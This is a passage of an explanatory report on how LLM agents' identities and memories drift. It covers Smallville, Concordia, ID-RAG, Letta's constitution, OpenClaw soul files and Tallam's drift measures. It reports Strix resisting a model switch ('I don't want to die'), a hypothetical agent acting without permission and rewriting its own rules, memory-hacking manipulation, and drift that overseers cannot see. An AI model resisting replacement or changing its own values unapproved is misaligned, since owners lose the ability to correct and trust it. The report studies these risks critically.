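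The paper does not trace Isabella's new interest in literature through the agent's memory, but there is an obvious way it could arise in the software. Another agent proposes a reading session, Isabella politely agrees, and the software stores the conversation. At the next reflection, the model generates a question about Isabella's passions, retrieves several friendly exchanges about Shakespeare, and infers that Isabella is interested in literature. Isabella was only being polite, but the mistaken inference is now in the memory stream, where a later reflection can cite it to support a broader claim, such as that Isabella wants to promote creativity in the community. Once the summary includes either statement, Isabella is likely to bring up literature unprompted, and those conversations are real evidence of an interest that began as an error.

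Isabella's answer might not reflect any change in its memory, because the question named English literature and an overly cooperative model might say yes to any question of that kind. Klaus's answers in the paper's appendix avoid this problem because the questions didn't suggest the topics it named. Klaus mentions writing and research on gentrification when asked for its interests. When asked what inspires it most at the moment, it lists local politics, medication development, mathematical patterns in nature and Abigail's art project. Several of these topics sound like the concerns of Klaus's neighbors. One agent's answers cannot establish how common this is, but they show how much the self-description depends on the question, because each question is a new query that retrieves different memories.

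*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls this problem *self-reinforcing error* and describes it as the central risk of reflective memory. Smallville lasted only two days, but if an agent works for weeks, a wrong reflection could influence thousands of its decisions. One remedy is to make the agent cite specific evidence. For example, it might have to point to three times a service failed before concluding that the service is unreliable.

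Park and colleagues' software already prompted the model for citations. These would help a reviewer find the conversations behind Isabella's interest in literature, but they would not have stopped the model from inferring that interest, because the conversations took place. A rule requiring evidence works better for claims about failed requests, which a program can count, than for claims about why an agent agreed to something.

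One advantage of a memory stream over a persona block is that new text doesn't replace old text. When Sam replaced a sentence in its block, the old sentence was no longer visible. Isabella's software keeps the original biography and all the observations, and any of them can still outrank a mistaken reflection in retrieval. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of safety risks in agents with memory, found that this design mostly retrieved raw observations, which limits how far one bad reflection can spread.

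Correcting the mistake is harder, though. Sam's owner could fix the persona block by changing one sentence. To remove Isabella's interest in literature, somebody would have to delete the reflection, every later reflection that relied on it, and probably the conversations about Shakespeare, or the model might draw the same conclusion again. The same openness to conversation also lets outsiders manipulate an agent. Park and colleagues warn of *memory hacking*, in which a carefully worded conversation convinces an agent of a past event that never happened. Their software also lets a user speak as an agent's "inner voice". When a user told John Lin in this way to run in the local election, John decided to run and told the family.

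### Concordia's agents ask what kind of person they are

Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues made this approach more flexible with Concordia, a software library for building simulated societies (*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, 2023). They based its model of decision-making on the work of the social theorists March and Olsen, who hold that people generally act as though they had answered three questions: What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does a person like me do in a situation like this?

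A Concordia agent can answer each question with a *component*, a piece of software that searches the agent's memory, usually has the model summarize what it finds, and stores the result as a short text. In one of the library's examples, about four friends snowed in at a pub, the agents have only these components. A more elaborate identity component uses the same summaries as Smallville: core characteristics, daily occupation and feeling about progress in life.

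Let $m_t$ be the agent's memory at time $t$, $z_t^i$ the text that component $i$ holds, and $z_t$ the texts of all the components together. The language model $p$ then produces the action $a_t$ and the next text of each component:

$$a_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^a(z_t)), \qquad z_{t+1}^i \sim p(\cdot \mid f^i(z_t, m_t))$$

The functions $f^a$ and $f^i$ arrange the texts into prompts, and the sign $\sim$ means that the model samples its output, so two runs can differ. The formula for the action does not include memory, so a past event affects what the agent does only if it appears in some component. The formula for the next texts includes the current texts $z_t$, so an agent's current answer to "What kind of person am I?" can influence its next answer.

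People sometimes infer who they are from what they have done. Vezhnevets and colleagues give the reasoning as "I do this often, so I must like to do it". That is a fair guess about somebody who is free to refuse, but a worse one about an agent trained to agree to almost everything, because its memory will contain many examples of agreement that it may misinterpret as enthusiasm.

Vezhnevets and colleagues built Concordia to simulate people, and they do not regard changes in an agent's self-description as a fault. They describe its agents as adapting by "re-articulating and communicating their descriptions of themselves" to one another. Designers can choose how much of this happens by setting a component to update after every action, less often for consistency, or never.

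Concordia can also save the text of every component next to the action that followed, which helps auditors trace mistakes. An auditor should suspect the language model if the action makes no sense given those texts, and otherwise check the components. Hosting a Shakespeare evening makes sense for a lover of literature, so in Isabella's case an auditor would check the identity component.

### Keeping identity out of the memory stream

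In *ID-RAG*, Platnick, Bengueddache and colleagues (2025) argue that agents should not have to infer their identity from a general memory. As the memory grows, trivial recent events crowd out the entries about core traits, and the agent becomes too easy for others to influence. Their system stores identity separately in a *knowledge graph*, a set of linked facts such as "Bob values modernization". Before each action, a language model selects the kinds of fact relevant to the agent's situation, and the software adds the matching facts to the prompt.

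The researchers tried this in one of Concordia's simulations, a mayoral election between a conservative candidate, Alice, and a progressive one, Bob. They compared agents that inferred their identity from memory, as in Smallville, with agents that used ID-RAG and agents that always received their complete identity text. They ran each kind of agent four times on each of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-7B, for seven simulated hours per run.

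Bob's identity text ranks rapid modernization above environmental sustainability. GPT-4.1 used this text to write Bob's early memories. The agent without a separate identity inferred from those memories that Bob was analytical, technologically driven and deeply committed to progress. The sample in the paper's appendix conveys Bob's temperament well, but it does not mention the environment, which a voter might want to know about.

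To measure *identity recall*, Platnick and colleagues gave each candidate a twenty-question quiz every simulated hour and scored the answers by how similar in meaning they were to the correct ones. Agents that inferred their identity averaged around 0.56 on GPT-4o, 0.53 on GPT-4o mini and 0.51 on Qwen, and their scores fell over the day on both GPT models. ID-RAG helped most on GPT-4o mini, where it raised Alice's seventh-hour score from 0.51 to 0.58 and Bob's from 0.52 to 0.60.

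Some gain was almost guaranteed, because the correct answers came from the identity graph and the ID-RAG agents could consult that graph during the quiz. The decline in the other agents is more informative, because their self-descriptions drifted from their starting identity within seven steps even though no one had edited anything.

The quiz tested what the agents said about themselves. To test how they acted, Platnick and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate how well every action fit the candidate's identity, from 1 to 10. ID-RAG raised Alice's ratings on both GPT models, and the complete identity text raised them further. Bob's results were less consistent. On Qwen, all the agents scored about 9, but only because they got stuck in repetitive conversations and did little that could have been out of character.

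The simulations also took less time with ID-RAG, 19% less on GPT-4o and 58% less on GPT-4o mini, which Platnick and colleagues attribute to fewer circular conversations. On GPT-4o mini, the average time fell from 524 minutes to 218, while simulations that gave agents the complete identity text took 409. A weaker model may do better with the few facts about itself that matter at the moment than with all of them, but four runs are few, and the speed of the provider's servers also affects the times.

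Alice's and Bob's identities could not change, because Platnick and colleagues wrote the agents' graphs by hand and kept them fixed. Their design includes a final step in which the agent updates its own graph with new beliefs and traits, but they left that step for future work. Ng and colleagues built something similar in *MicroVerse*, which adds an editable identity profile to Smallville's reflective memory.

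## The view that an agent should develop its own character

Platnick and colleagues fixed Alice's and Bob's identities to keep the candidates in character. Letta's developers instead want their agents to develop their own identities. When Letta released the *Context Constitution*, it said its software is meant to give agents "real ownership of their context". The document states that "context is selfhood" and that an agent should prefer the identity it forms through experience to the one its model came with. OpenClaw gives each new agent a default SOUL.md that opens with "You're becoming someone" and closes with "This file is yours to evolve."

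Some builders talk about their agents as parents would. In *Strix the Stateful Agent* (2025), the programmer Tim Kellogg describes an assistant built to help with ADHD and quotes its remark that the work is less like building software than "raising software". Hailey, a Bluesky developer, has an agent on the site called Penny, which is labeled a "digital daughter" (longform.social, *AI Agents on (in?) the Atmosphere*, 2026). Hailey chose to let Penny "evolve and take the path that they find most interesting" (Underwood, *The marionette theater of AI*, 2026).

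These agents start with some character already in place. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, found the first template files dry and asked a personal agent to rewrite them with its own personality. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, Steinberger calls the results "my agent's children". Letta's developers don't want constant change, and the constitution calls for some conservatism because an agent that gives up its identity whenever a user objects can't form one. It also warns that an agent that has grown blunt through many small edits could lose that trait in a single tidy-up of its prompt.

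### Circumstances the author did not foresee

Moto, an assistant that West AI Labs runs on OpenClaw, argues in an essay on the moto-westai site that whoever writes a persona in advance knows little about the job or the user. It calls a static personality "dead on arrival" because a system prompt describes what an agent should be rather than what it has become.

Bau Lab's guide describes the alternative as an agent growing into its environment. In its account, a new agent is generic, but a week later it has an email account, a browser, opinions about AI identity and a dispute with its sibling agent about which of them coordinates better. The guide compares the agent to an animal that has "molted" and grown a shell that fits.

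Most of the adaptations the guide lists are changes to tools and software, though. Agents installed an email bridge, replaced missing libraries, and wrote a startup script to stop the fault from recurring. The opinions and the feud are closer to character, but the guide doesn't report whether they entered SOUL.md or made the agents more useful. Mira, one of the lab's agents, says in its introduction that it cold-emailed everyone in the lab until somebody told it to stop, so in that case a person noticed the poor fit.

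An agent can often adapt by learning a fact, without revising its character. Sam, the office assistant, could have adapted this way by using its "human" block. *Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026), a system for agents that play a persona, builds this distinction into its design by separating lasting "persona beliefs" from "persona states", which record how those beliefs appear in the present situation. The system revises the beliefs only after looking for the cause of a change and testing the proposed revision on the agent's behavior.

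Sometimes the description itself is wrong. If Sam's persona called for constant cheerfulness and Sam worked for a funeral director, deleting that line would fix the problem better than adding any fact about the user. But Sam's owner could delete it too, so the need for a change doesn't settle which of them should make it.

### Failings the agent has noticed

An agent that records its mistakes can avoid repeating them. Letta's constitution tells agents to look for patterns in their errors and check whether their prompts correct for them. Strix has a memory block called "limitations" alongside its persona and values blocks. Kellogg also had Strix log errors and the reasons for its decisions, and found the log extremely helpful in explaining what had happened and helping Strix fix faults.

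Moto says it found that it talked too much in group chats and made a rule about it. It also says it learned that its human preferred action to requests for permission, which shaped what its file calls its "core truths". The group chat rule is easy to check by counting the messages. The lesson about permission is nearly the same as the one Sam drew from "just sort it out", and it could be wrong for the same reasons.

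Letta's formal account of learning makes the difference clearer. In *Continual Learning in Token Space* (2025), Letta treats an agent as a pair: the model's weights $\theta$ and the learned context $C$, meaning the text that shapes its behavior. The agent faces a series of tasks, and a loss $L_t$ measures how badly it does on task $t$. If the weights stay fixed, the aim is to choose the text for each task so that the total loss is as small as possible:

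$$\min_{C_1,\ldots,C_T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t(\theta, C_t)$$

For a programming task, failed tests can supply the loss. It is much harder to find a loss for a self-description such as "I am curious" or "I act quickly". The user's silence is a poor substitute, as it was when Sam cancelled the subscriptions. According to Letta's constitution, edits of this kind will often have no explicit reward or verification, so the agent has to watch their effects and adjust.

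Agents' memories have a mixed record even in ordinary work. In *Memory Models: Towards Agents That Learn* (2026), Letta reports that memories written by general-purpose models either become generic and lose detail after repeated refinement or stay too specific to be useful elsewhere. Letta also reports that these memories don't consistently change an agent's behavior between sessions, even on the same model. These findings concern memory in general, and the benefits that Kellogg and Bau Lab describe come mostly from remembered facts, repairs and procedures. Those benefits are weak evidence that an agent would improve its own values, where errors are harder to detect.

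Void's memory records both successes and failures at correcting itself, and people prompted many of these attempts. After Void treated another account with what its notes call "misapplied aggression", its administrator ordered it to end conversations more calmly, and Void wrote that down as a protocol. Another note permanently forbids the emoticon ":3" and describes its use as "a recurring issue".

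### A file that people can read

Letta argues that what an agent learns, such as how to be careful, is easier to inspect and change when it is stored as text than when it is stored in the model's weights. People can read the text, correct it, compare two versions and delete what they don't want, whereas they can't read weights directly and need systematic testing to find a change in them. Letta adds that if an edit to the text does harm, "rolling back is trivial".

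An agent's old self-description is easy to restore, but doing so may not restore its earlier behavior. Tallam found that behavior did not return to its baseline if the agent had already accumulated memories under the new description.

Readable text also protects people only if someone reads it. Steinberger allows agents to change their soul file "with the one condition that I wanna know", and adds that the tool calls would reveal any change anyway. A developer who watches tool calls would see the change, but an owner who talks to the agent over WhatsApp may see only the messages it sends. OpenClaw's template instructs the agent to tell the user about changes, but this relies on the agent to report on itself, and a busy owner can acknowledge the message without opening the file.

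Void's backups are public, but its persona block contains duplicated rules, which suggests that nobody was proofreading it closely. A subtle change in outlook would be harder to spot than a repeated rule.

Some designs require a person to act before a change can spread. In *L3M* (2026), a system for agents that extend themselves, several agents can share a persona. Each can freely edit its own copy, but only a human can publish a new version for the others, because a persona becomes the highest-privilege text its agents read. The software also saves the assembled prompt at the start of each agent's log, so an investigator can see what the agent saw. The publishing rule protects the shared persona better than the individual agent, which can still rewrite the copy it runs on.

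Kellogg's arrangement is similar, except that it restricts changes to the code. Strix may edit its working files at any time, provided it commits the changes so that Kellogg can follow them. Changes to its program take effect only after Kellogg deploys them by hand. If the aim is to control what the agent becomes, changes to its values may deserve as much attention as changes to its code.

### Surviving a change of model

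Letta writes, "The weights are temporary; the learned context is what persists." Companies often replace their models, and an agent whose character depended on one model would lose that character at the next upgrade. If the character is stored in a file, the owner can move the file to the new model.

Void puts the same idea more strongly in *Technical Analysis of the Void Entity*, a blog post from September 2025: "The model is the engine, but the memory is the self." In *Emergent Identity*, it compares itself to the Ship of Theseus, the ship in an old puzzle whose planks are replaced one by one. Void argues that it would still be the same entity if its model changed and its memories remained, as a cargo stays the same when it moves to another vessel.

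"Memory" covers several things here, and some have more influence than others. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) separates two of them, the conversation history and the persona text, by examining a fault in an OpenClaw-based agent called Paul. Paul had begun to speak of "Paul" as somebody else. The software had supplied the persona text only when a session started. On later turns, the whole conversation was still in the context window, but the persona was no longer in the system prompt.

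Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault on the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. Each session included at least one "heartbeat", a scheduled message that wakes the agent to check for work, followed by a message from a person. The fault appeared in 37 of 40 sessions without the persona text and in none of the 20 sessions that included it on every turn. When the fault occurred, the agent failed to recognize that the person was addressing it, treated Paul as a third party, or answered with the code meant for heartbeats. Restoring the text made the agent respond as Paul again in all ten sessions where this was tested.

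Normal conversation could hide the loss of the persona. Some agents without the persona text resumed normal chat after the user corrected them, but when Fraile Navarro asked 18 of these who was speaking, only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that still had the text. Conversation alone could sometimes sustain the persona for a while. In 20 sessions where a rich exchange with a person replaced the heartbeat, no agent disowned Paul.

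These results support part of Void's claim, that a stored description can keep an agent in an identity that differs from its model's default. They count against the larger claim that the memory is the self, because an agent with its whole conversation intact went back to being Claude. Every session used the same model, so the experiment can't show whether Paul would have persisted on a different one.

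Letta's *Red-teaming the Context Constitution* (2026) tests agents on 17 principles drawn from that constitution, such as identifying with one's past. Another model spent up to 20 turns pressing each agent to abandon them. Nearly every model described itself as temporary at some point. Instructing agents not to do this helped, especially with newer models, but they slipped back under continued pressure. In one scenario, the user says the agent's model has just changed and invites it to start afresh. This tests what an agent says about a change of model, which may differ from what persists through a real one.

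Letta counts these denials as failures, but some may have been accurate. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, eventually said that its memories had not come from conversations it had taken part in. The researchers had injected its memories and message history for the test. The agent would have scored better if it had wrongly accepted them as its own past.

A strong attachment to a continuing identity also has a drawback. When Kellogg suggested moving Strix from Claude Opus to Gemini, Strix argued against it, asked whether money was the reason and said, "I don't want to die." Under Void's theory, nobody would have died, because Strix's persona and memories were stored outside the model. Letta itself observes that developers avoid training models to think of themselves as having a future, because that could encourage them to preserve themselves in unsafe ways.

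### What agents' statements are evidence of

Void and Strix disagree about what a change of model would mean. S1nth, an agent quoted in *Autoreflection* (2026), gives another answer, that identity is "the API we expose to the world", so continuity lies in what an agent does. People disagree about personal identity too, but an agent's prompt can sometimes be read, and Void's explains a good deal of its view.

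The August 2025 prompt in Pfiffer's repository, *a digital person for bluesky*, includes the instruction "You are your persona." The persona block states that it "dictates who I am," that it overrides all other instructions and memories, and that Void's identity doesn't depend on any specific physical form. A month later, Void said its recent reflections had confirmed the primacy of memory over the model, while *Emergent Identity* credits a conversation with the AI researcher Lynn Cole with clarifying the distinction. The reflections or the conversation may have helped with the wording, but most of the idea was already in the text that Void read before every reply.

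The same prompt lists Void's hypotheses, which are supposed to come with supporting evidence. One is that Void is developing from a "sensitive" state to a "grown up" one. Void gives it the maximum confidence, 1.0, and cites no evidence.

Void's general instructions forbid it to say that it is an AI, but its persona block calls it a digital entity, and Void freely says that it is one. Its statements therefore show which of two conflicting texts it followed, but they don't reveal an inner self apart from those texts. A researcher looking for such a self would have to change the prompt and see which answers stayed the same. When Fraile Navarro did this with Paul, the answer to "who am I talking to right now?" mostly changed with the prompt.

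*Autoreflection* likewise finds that agents' reflective voice more likely comes from the harness, the software around the model, than from the training data. Underwood judges bots as theater, and thinks Void succeeds as a character because its stiff, robotic diction never slips, but dislikes speeches about self-discovery from what Underwood likens to a ventriloquist's puppet. This is a judgment of taste, and Underwood leaves open whether bots have inner lives. Void calls its development "administrator-guided evolution", which fits the evidence better than self-creation does, because its persona block was read-only a month earlier.

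### Whether borrowed values can be an agent's own

If Pfiffer controls Void's persona and a company trained its model, it may seem that no part of Void's character can be its own. *On the incoherence of pure self-creation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers a similar worry raised by Claude. When asked about its "soul doc", which describes the character its training was meant to produce, Claude said that training might also have produced its endorsement of the values in that document.

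The essay's answer draws on *compatibilism*, the view that a person can be free even though their choices have causes beyond their control. The philosopher Galen Strawson argued that nothing can control its own origin. To choose its first values, a being would need values to choose by, and those would have to come from somewhere too. Humans get theirs from evolution, culture and chance. The essay therefore counts values as one's own, even if one did not create them, if they are coherent, one endorses them on reflection, and they shape one's behavior in the ways one would like.

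This removes one objection to a written character, because a value can be the agent's own even if an owner, a template or another agent supplied it. But the same reasoning applies to values that come from training. If Claude endorses the carefulness that Anthropic trained into it, that carefulness is as much its own as anything it might later write in a file. So the argument doesn't support Letta's advice that an agent should prefer the identity formed by experience.

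The conditions are also hard to verify. Sam might reflect and still endorse acting quickly, but a week earlier, with the old sentence in its persona, it might have endorsed being careful with equal conviction. By the essay's own standards, this doesn't make the value any less Sam's, but it does make Sam's endorsement very weak evidence that the change was good. Claude's reply that the argument did help is also weak evidence, for much the same reason that Isabella's enthusiasm for Shakespeare was.

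The essay doesn't assume that Claude has a mind, and allows that it may be best to treat such minds as a kind of fiction. Even if Sam had a mind and met every condition, its employer would still have a say in how it handles the accounts, because a thief can also hold coherent values, endorse them on reflection and live by them.

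## The view that small edits add up to a change nobody approved

A value can be an agent's own even if nobody else agreed to it. Sam's employer took Sam on as an assistant that asked before it acted, and nobody at the office decided to replace it with one that cancels subscriptions without asking. On Monday, Sam replaced one sentence in its self-description, and later that week, while tidying up, it deleted the reason for the change. Both edits made sense to Sam at the time.

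Tallam regards this kind of drift as the typical way a self-modifying agent goes wrong, and as more likely than a sudden turn to hostility. It can happen without the agent deceiving anyone or having an inner life. *Agent Governance for Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2026), a literature review, argues that if agents change their own prompts, memories and workflows while in use, a test passed before release is weaker evidence of how they will behave afterward.

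### Five layers and two measures of drift

Tallam's five layers are pretraining, post-training, self-narrative, memory, and weight changes during use. `SOUL.md` and `persona.md` belong to self-narrative, and memory includes how the agent decides what is worth storing. The last layer covers any process in which the agent's behavior helps retrain the model it runs on. Sam, like most agents today, has no such process.

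A change in one layer can spread to the others. Sam's new sentence about acting quickly affects what Sam notices and therefore what it writes down. If somebody later trained a model on Sam's logs, the sentence would affect the weights too. The retrained model may then act differently on the same sentence because, in Tallam's terms, the self-narrative is an instruction and the weights are its interpreter.

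To measure how far an agent has moved between times $t_0$ and $t_1$, Tallam defines *total drift*:

$$D = \alpha_1 d_1 + \alpha_2 d_2 + \alpha_3 d_3 + \alpha_4 d_4 + \alpha_5 d_5$$

Here $d_\ell$ is the distance that layer $\ell$ has moved between the two times, and $\alpha_\ell$ is a weight for how much the layer matters to safety. Overseers never see the agent's whole state $x_t$. They see some part of it, $O(x_t)$, such as the identity file, a few logs and the agent's replies. *Observable drift* is the distance $d_O$ that this visible part has moved:

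$$D_{\text{obs}} = d_O\!\left(O(x_{t_0}), O(x_{t_1})\right)$$

Tallam mainly worries that $D$ can grow much faster than $D_{\text{obs}}$. The formulas don't specify the distances or weights, so they organize the problem but don't yield a number for a real agent.

*SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which observable drift could be zero. SemaClaw is an open-source framework for teams of agents, each with a permanent name, a SOUL.md file and its own memory. A coordinating agent splits up a job and names the agent that should do each part. The software then looks for a registered agent with exactly that name, ignoring only differences in capitalization.

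Suppose one of the agents is called "code-reviewer". The software writes its first SOUL.md when somebody registers it, and the user or the agent can edit the file later. If enough edits turn the reviewer into a general assistant, the coordinator still finds it under the same name and keeps sending it code. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that SemaClaw cannot detect this. Their example is hypothetical, and a coordinator that read the whole file before each assignment might well catch the mismatch. But it would not catch a change in how the agent reviewed code if that change came from the agent's memories and the file was still accurate.

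Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, distinguish "talking like a stable self" from being organized like one, which helps in thinking about that second case. Over a day's work, Sam might mention both its rule about asking and its list of deleted files, yet use neither at the moment it deletes something. Tallam uses the same distinction to argue that a stable self-description is a poor measure of whether an agent is stable. The measure gets worse once overseers rely on it, because behavior can then change through memory or weights while the text they check stays the same.

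### Why the file scores low and memory scores high

Given all this, one might expect Tallam to rate the identity file as the most dangerous layer. It gets the lowest score of the five. Tallam gives every layer four properties between 0 and 1: how fast it changes, how easily people can observe it, how easily they can reverse a change, and how strongly it affects later behavior (its *coupling*). These combine into a *governance load*, a rough score for how hard the layer is to oversee:

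$$\text{load} = \frac{\text{rate of change} \times \text{coupling} \times (1 - \text{reversibility})}{\text{observability} + 0.05}$$

The 0.05 keeps the result from exploding when observability is close to zero.

| Layer | Rate of change | Coupling | Reversibility | Observability | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight changes during use | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
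| Post-training | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Pretraining | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Self-narrative | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

For self-narrative, the calculation is 1.00 × 0.50 × 0.05 / 1.05 = 0.024, which rounds to 0.02. For memory, it is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.65 / 0.60 = 0.607, which rounds to 0.61.

Tallam picked the inputs to show how the formula works and did not measure them on any agent, so the table illustrates why memory is harder to govern than an identity file but is not evidence that it is 25 times as hard. An owner can read SOUL.md, compare it with last week's version and put the old text back, so the file is easy to govern even though it changes faster than any other layer. But suppose that after a month Sam has stored several hundred notes, including a true and seemingly harmless one that the user said thanks when Sam sorted the contracts without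 asking. To undo the effects of Sam's quickness, the owner would have to work out which notes exist only because Sam was being quick, and how much each of them now influences Sam.

Most of the gap between the two scores comes from reversibility, which is 0.95 for the file and 0.35 for memory. The formula multiplies by one minus reversibility, which is 0.05 for the file and 0.65 for memory, a 13-fold difference. Whether 0.95 is fair depends on whether reversing a change means restoring the file's old text or the agent's old conduct. If the file's reversibility were also 0.35 and everything else stayed the same, its load would rise from 0.02 to 0.31.

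The perfect score for observability is also generous, since it assumes that somebody reads the edits. Agents of Chaos' *Memory Dashboard* (2026) records 707 edits to text files by three agents on the chat platform Discord over 22 days in February 2026, or about eleven per agent per day. Only 71 of these were to the agents' main memory files. The rest were spread across other files, such as essays, daily logs and task lists, so a reviewer looking for changes of character would first have to find the relevant edits. Oddly, cutting observability to 0.55 raises the file's load only to 0.04, because the formula assumes that an unread edit is still easy to undo.

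### Why reversal gets harder with delay

That assumption becomes less plausible the longer an edit stands. If Sam's owner had restored the old sentence on Monday afternoon, Sam would have been as careful as before, because nothing else would have changed yet. By the end of the week, the owner would also have to deal with Sam's notes about the subscriptions. After three months, Sam's memory might contain a hundred examples of acting first and hardly any of asking. The restored sentence, "I am careful and ask before acting", would then conflict with nearly everything else Sam can read about itself, and at the next reflection Sam might well "correct" the file to match its record.

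Tallam calls this the *ratchet problem*, after the tool that turns easily in one direction and resists turning back. Tallam's small experiments fit the idea, though they can't yet show that memory is the cause. If the argument is right, slow review is itself a risk, and owners should set the pace of review by the deepest layer that can change, which may not be the easiest to read. For example, an owner who checks SOUL.md once a month while the agent writes memories every hour would be checking too late and in the wrong place.

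On this view, approving edits one at a time isn't enough. Suppose a reviewer measures a trait on a scale and rejects any edit that moves it by more than 0.05. Twenty edits could each pass and together move the trait by a full point. Tallam therefore recommends recording how the agent behaves at the start, testing it again at intervals and raising an alarm when the total difference gets too large. A developer's post about agents that rewrite their own prompts, *self editing agents face ship of theseus task drift*, similarly recommends comparing every edit with the original specification and keeping goals and constraints where the agent can't edit them.

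Tallam proposes a new kind of permission that covers which changes an agent may make to itself, how fast it may make them, and who has to review them. Companies already control what an agent may access and do, but they rarely set these limits on how it changes itself. Tallam distinguishes this "authorization to become" from authorization to act.

### A toy model of the loop

Simple arithmetic can show how much small edits might change an agent over time. The following model is this report's own illustration.

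Take one trait, such as Sam's quickness, and treat it as a number. Let $m$ be the quickness that training gave the model, $s$ the quickness that the self-description states, and $b$ the quickness of Sam's actual conduct. The weight $w$, between 0 and 1, is how much the file counts:

$$b = (1-w)\,m + w\,s$$

At each revision, Sam looks at its own conduct and misreads it slightly, always in the same direction. It might, for instance, take every silence from the user as approval of speed. Call this steady bias $e$. Sam then believes its quickness to be $b + e$ and moves the description a fraction $r$ of the way there:

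$$s_{\text{new}} = s + r\,(b + e - s)$$

Because $b - s$ equals $(1-w)(m-s)$, each revision changes the description by

$$s_{\text{new}} - s = r\,\big[(1-w)(m-s) + e\big]$$

The first term in the brackets pulls the description back toward the trained character, and the second pushes it away. The pull gets stronger as the description moves off, until the two cancel and the description stops changing at

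$$s^{*} = m + \frac{e}{1-w}$$

Suppose $m$ is 0 and a difference of 1 is one that any user would notice at once. With a bias of 0.1, the description settles 0.2 away from the trained character if $w$ is 0.5, and 1.0 away if $w$ is 0.9. Conduct settles 0.1 away in the first case and 0.9 away in the second. If $w$ is 1, the file alone determines conduct, so nothing pulls the description back toward the trained character and it never settles.

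The weight also determines how long the change takes. Each revision multiplies the remaining distance to the resting point by $1 - r(1-w)$. With $r$ at 0.2, that is 0.9 when $w$ is 0.5 and 0.98 when $w$ is 0.9, so the description covers half of the remaining distance in about 7 revisions in the first case and about 34 in the second. Starting from $s = m$, the description moves as follows:

| Revisions | $w = 0.5$ | $w = 0.9$ | $w = 1$ |
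|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 2.00 |

The first edit is the same size in all three columns, and no later edit is larger. A reviewer who had seen only the first ten edits would have trouble telling an agent that is about to settle from one that will drift five times as far or one that will never stop drifting. If the bias remains, restoring the file helps only for a while. When $w$ is 0.5, the description is halfway back to its drifted state 7 revisions after the file is restored.

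A real agent's character isn't a single number, and nobody has measured $w$ or $e$ for one. If the misreadings varied at random around zero, the description would fluctuate around $m$, or wander without limit if $w$ were 1. The model also leaves out memory, so it predicts that restoring the file restores conduct completely. If Tallam is right about the ratchet, it overstates how well this repair works.

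### Where a steady bias could come from

One agent's account of its own edits suggests a source for $e$. M-CARE's *Audience-Driven Shell Drift (ADSD)* (2026), one of a series of case reports that describe agents' faults in medical terms, concerns Hazel_OC, an agent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Hazel_OC reviewed the 23 edits it had made to its SOUL.md in four weeks and attributed eleven to upvotes on Moltbook, five to security incidents, four to requests from its owner, and three to its own reflection.

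One instruction changed every week. It began as "Be helpful and accurate." After an opinionated post scored three times the agent's average, it became an instruction to have opinions. After a rant against flattery went viral, it became an instruction to be genuinely helpful and skip the compliments. In the fourth week, after bilingual posts drew 40% more comments, it was in Chinese and called for a gentle, cute and natural tone. Each version follows understandably from the posts that prompted it, but the last has nothing to do with accuracy. Upvotes act like the bias in the toy model, pushing every revision toward whatever the audience rewards.

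The evidence is thin. M-CARE considers the case unusually well documented because the file's version history is an objective record. But that history shows only what changed and when, and the explanation of why is the agent's own interpretation. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* adds that many of the most popular X posts about Moltbook were fake, and that it can be impossible to tell whether a person was involved in writing a given Moltbook post. The case is best read as an example of how a steady bias might work, but it can't show how often one occurs.

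### Signs that drift levels off

In the toy model, drift stops by itself unless the file determines everything. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) propose a similar equation for drift within a conversation and report that this drift levels off. They had small and mid-sized models rewrite a passage over eight turns under fixed rules, such as three bullet points in an academic tone, while new instructions increasingly conflicted with those rules. At every turn, they measured how far the model's next-word probabilities were from GPT-4.1's. They ran a second test with models playing customers of a shop and an airline.

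Divergence went up and down but did not keep growing. Dongre and colleagues estimated the level where it tended to settle by fitting a straight line to its turn-by-turn change against its current level. In the rewriting task, this level was about 20.4 for Llama 3.1 8B, and reminders of the original rules lowered it to 17.6. For the larger Llama 3.1 70B, it rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7. In the customer conversations, reminders reduced average divergence by 6% to 12%.

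Dongre and colleagues interpret the downward slope of these lines as a restoring force. But without reminders the slopes were between about −1.0 and −1.4, and we would expect a slope of −1 if nothing carried over from one turn to the next. Lower values would then tend to follow high ones simply because the high ones were unusual. The result is good evidence that divergence didn't build up in these conversations, but weak evidence that anything pulled it back. The corresponding slopes in the toy model are −0.1 and −0.02, and drift that slow would hardly be visible in eight turns.

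In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied much longer interactions. They collected 57 real sessions with coding agents, the longest with 2,484 user turns. At various points they copied the conversation, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favorite programming language was, and threw the copy away so the question couldn't affect the session. They compared the answers with those the same model gave after an equal length of meaningless filler. A model might say it had no preferences after the filler but pick Python after hours of coding.

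This shift was already present a tenth of the way through the sessions and shrank slightly after that. Summarizing the conversation to save space neither removed it nor made it worse. Parts of unrelated sessions produced a similar shift, so the cause seems to be real coding work in general rather than the gradual effect of one particular history. A short reminder that the model was an AI assistant without preferences almost completely reversed the shift in nearly every model. The size of the shift is less certain, because the AI models that Ding and colleagues used as judges disagreed even about the direction of the average shift. The size also varied between the models tested. In a September 2026 extension, the shift was large for Claude Opus 5 and close to zero for GPT-6.

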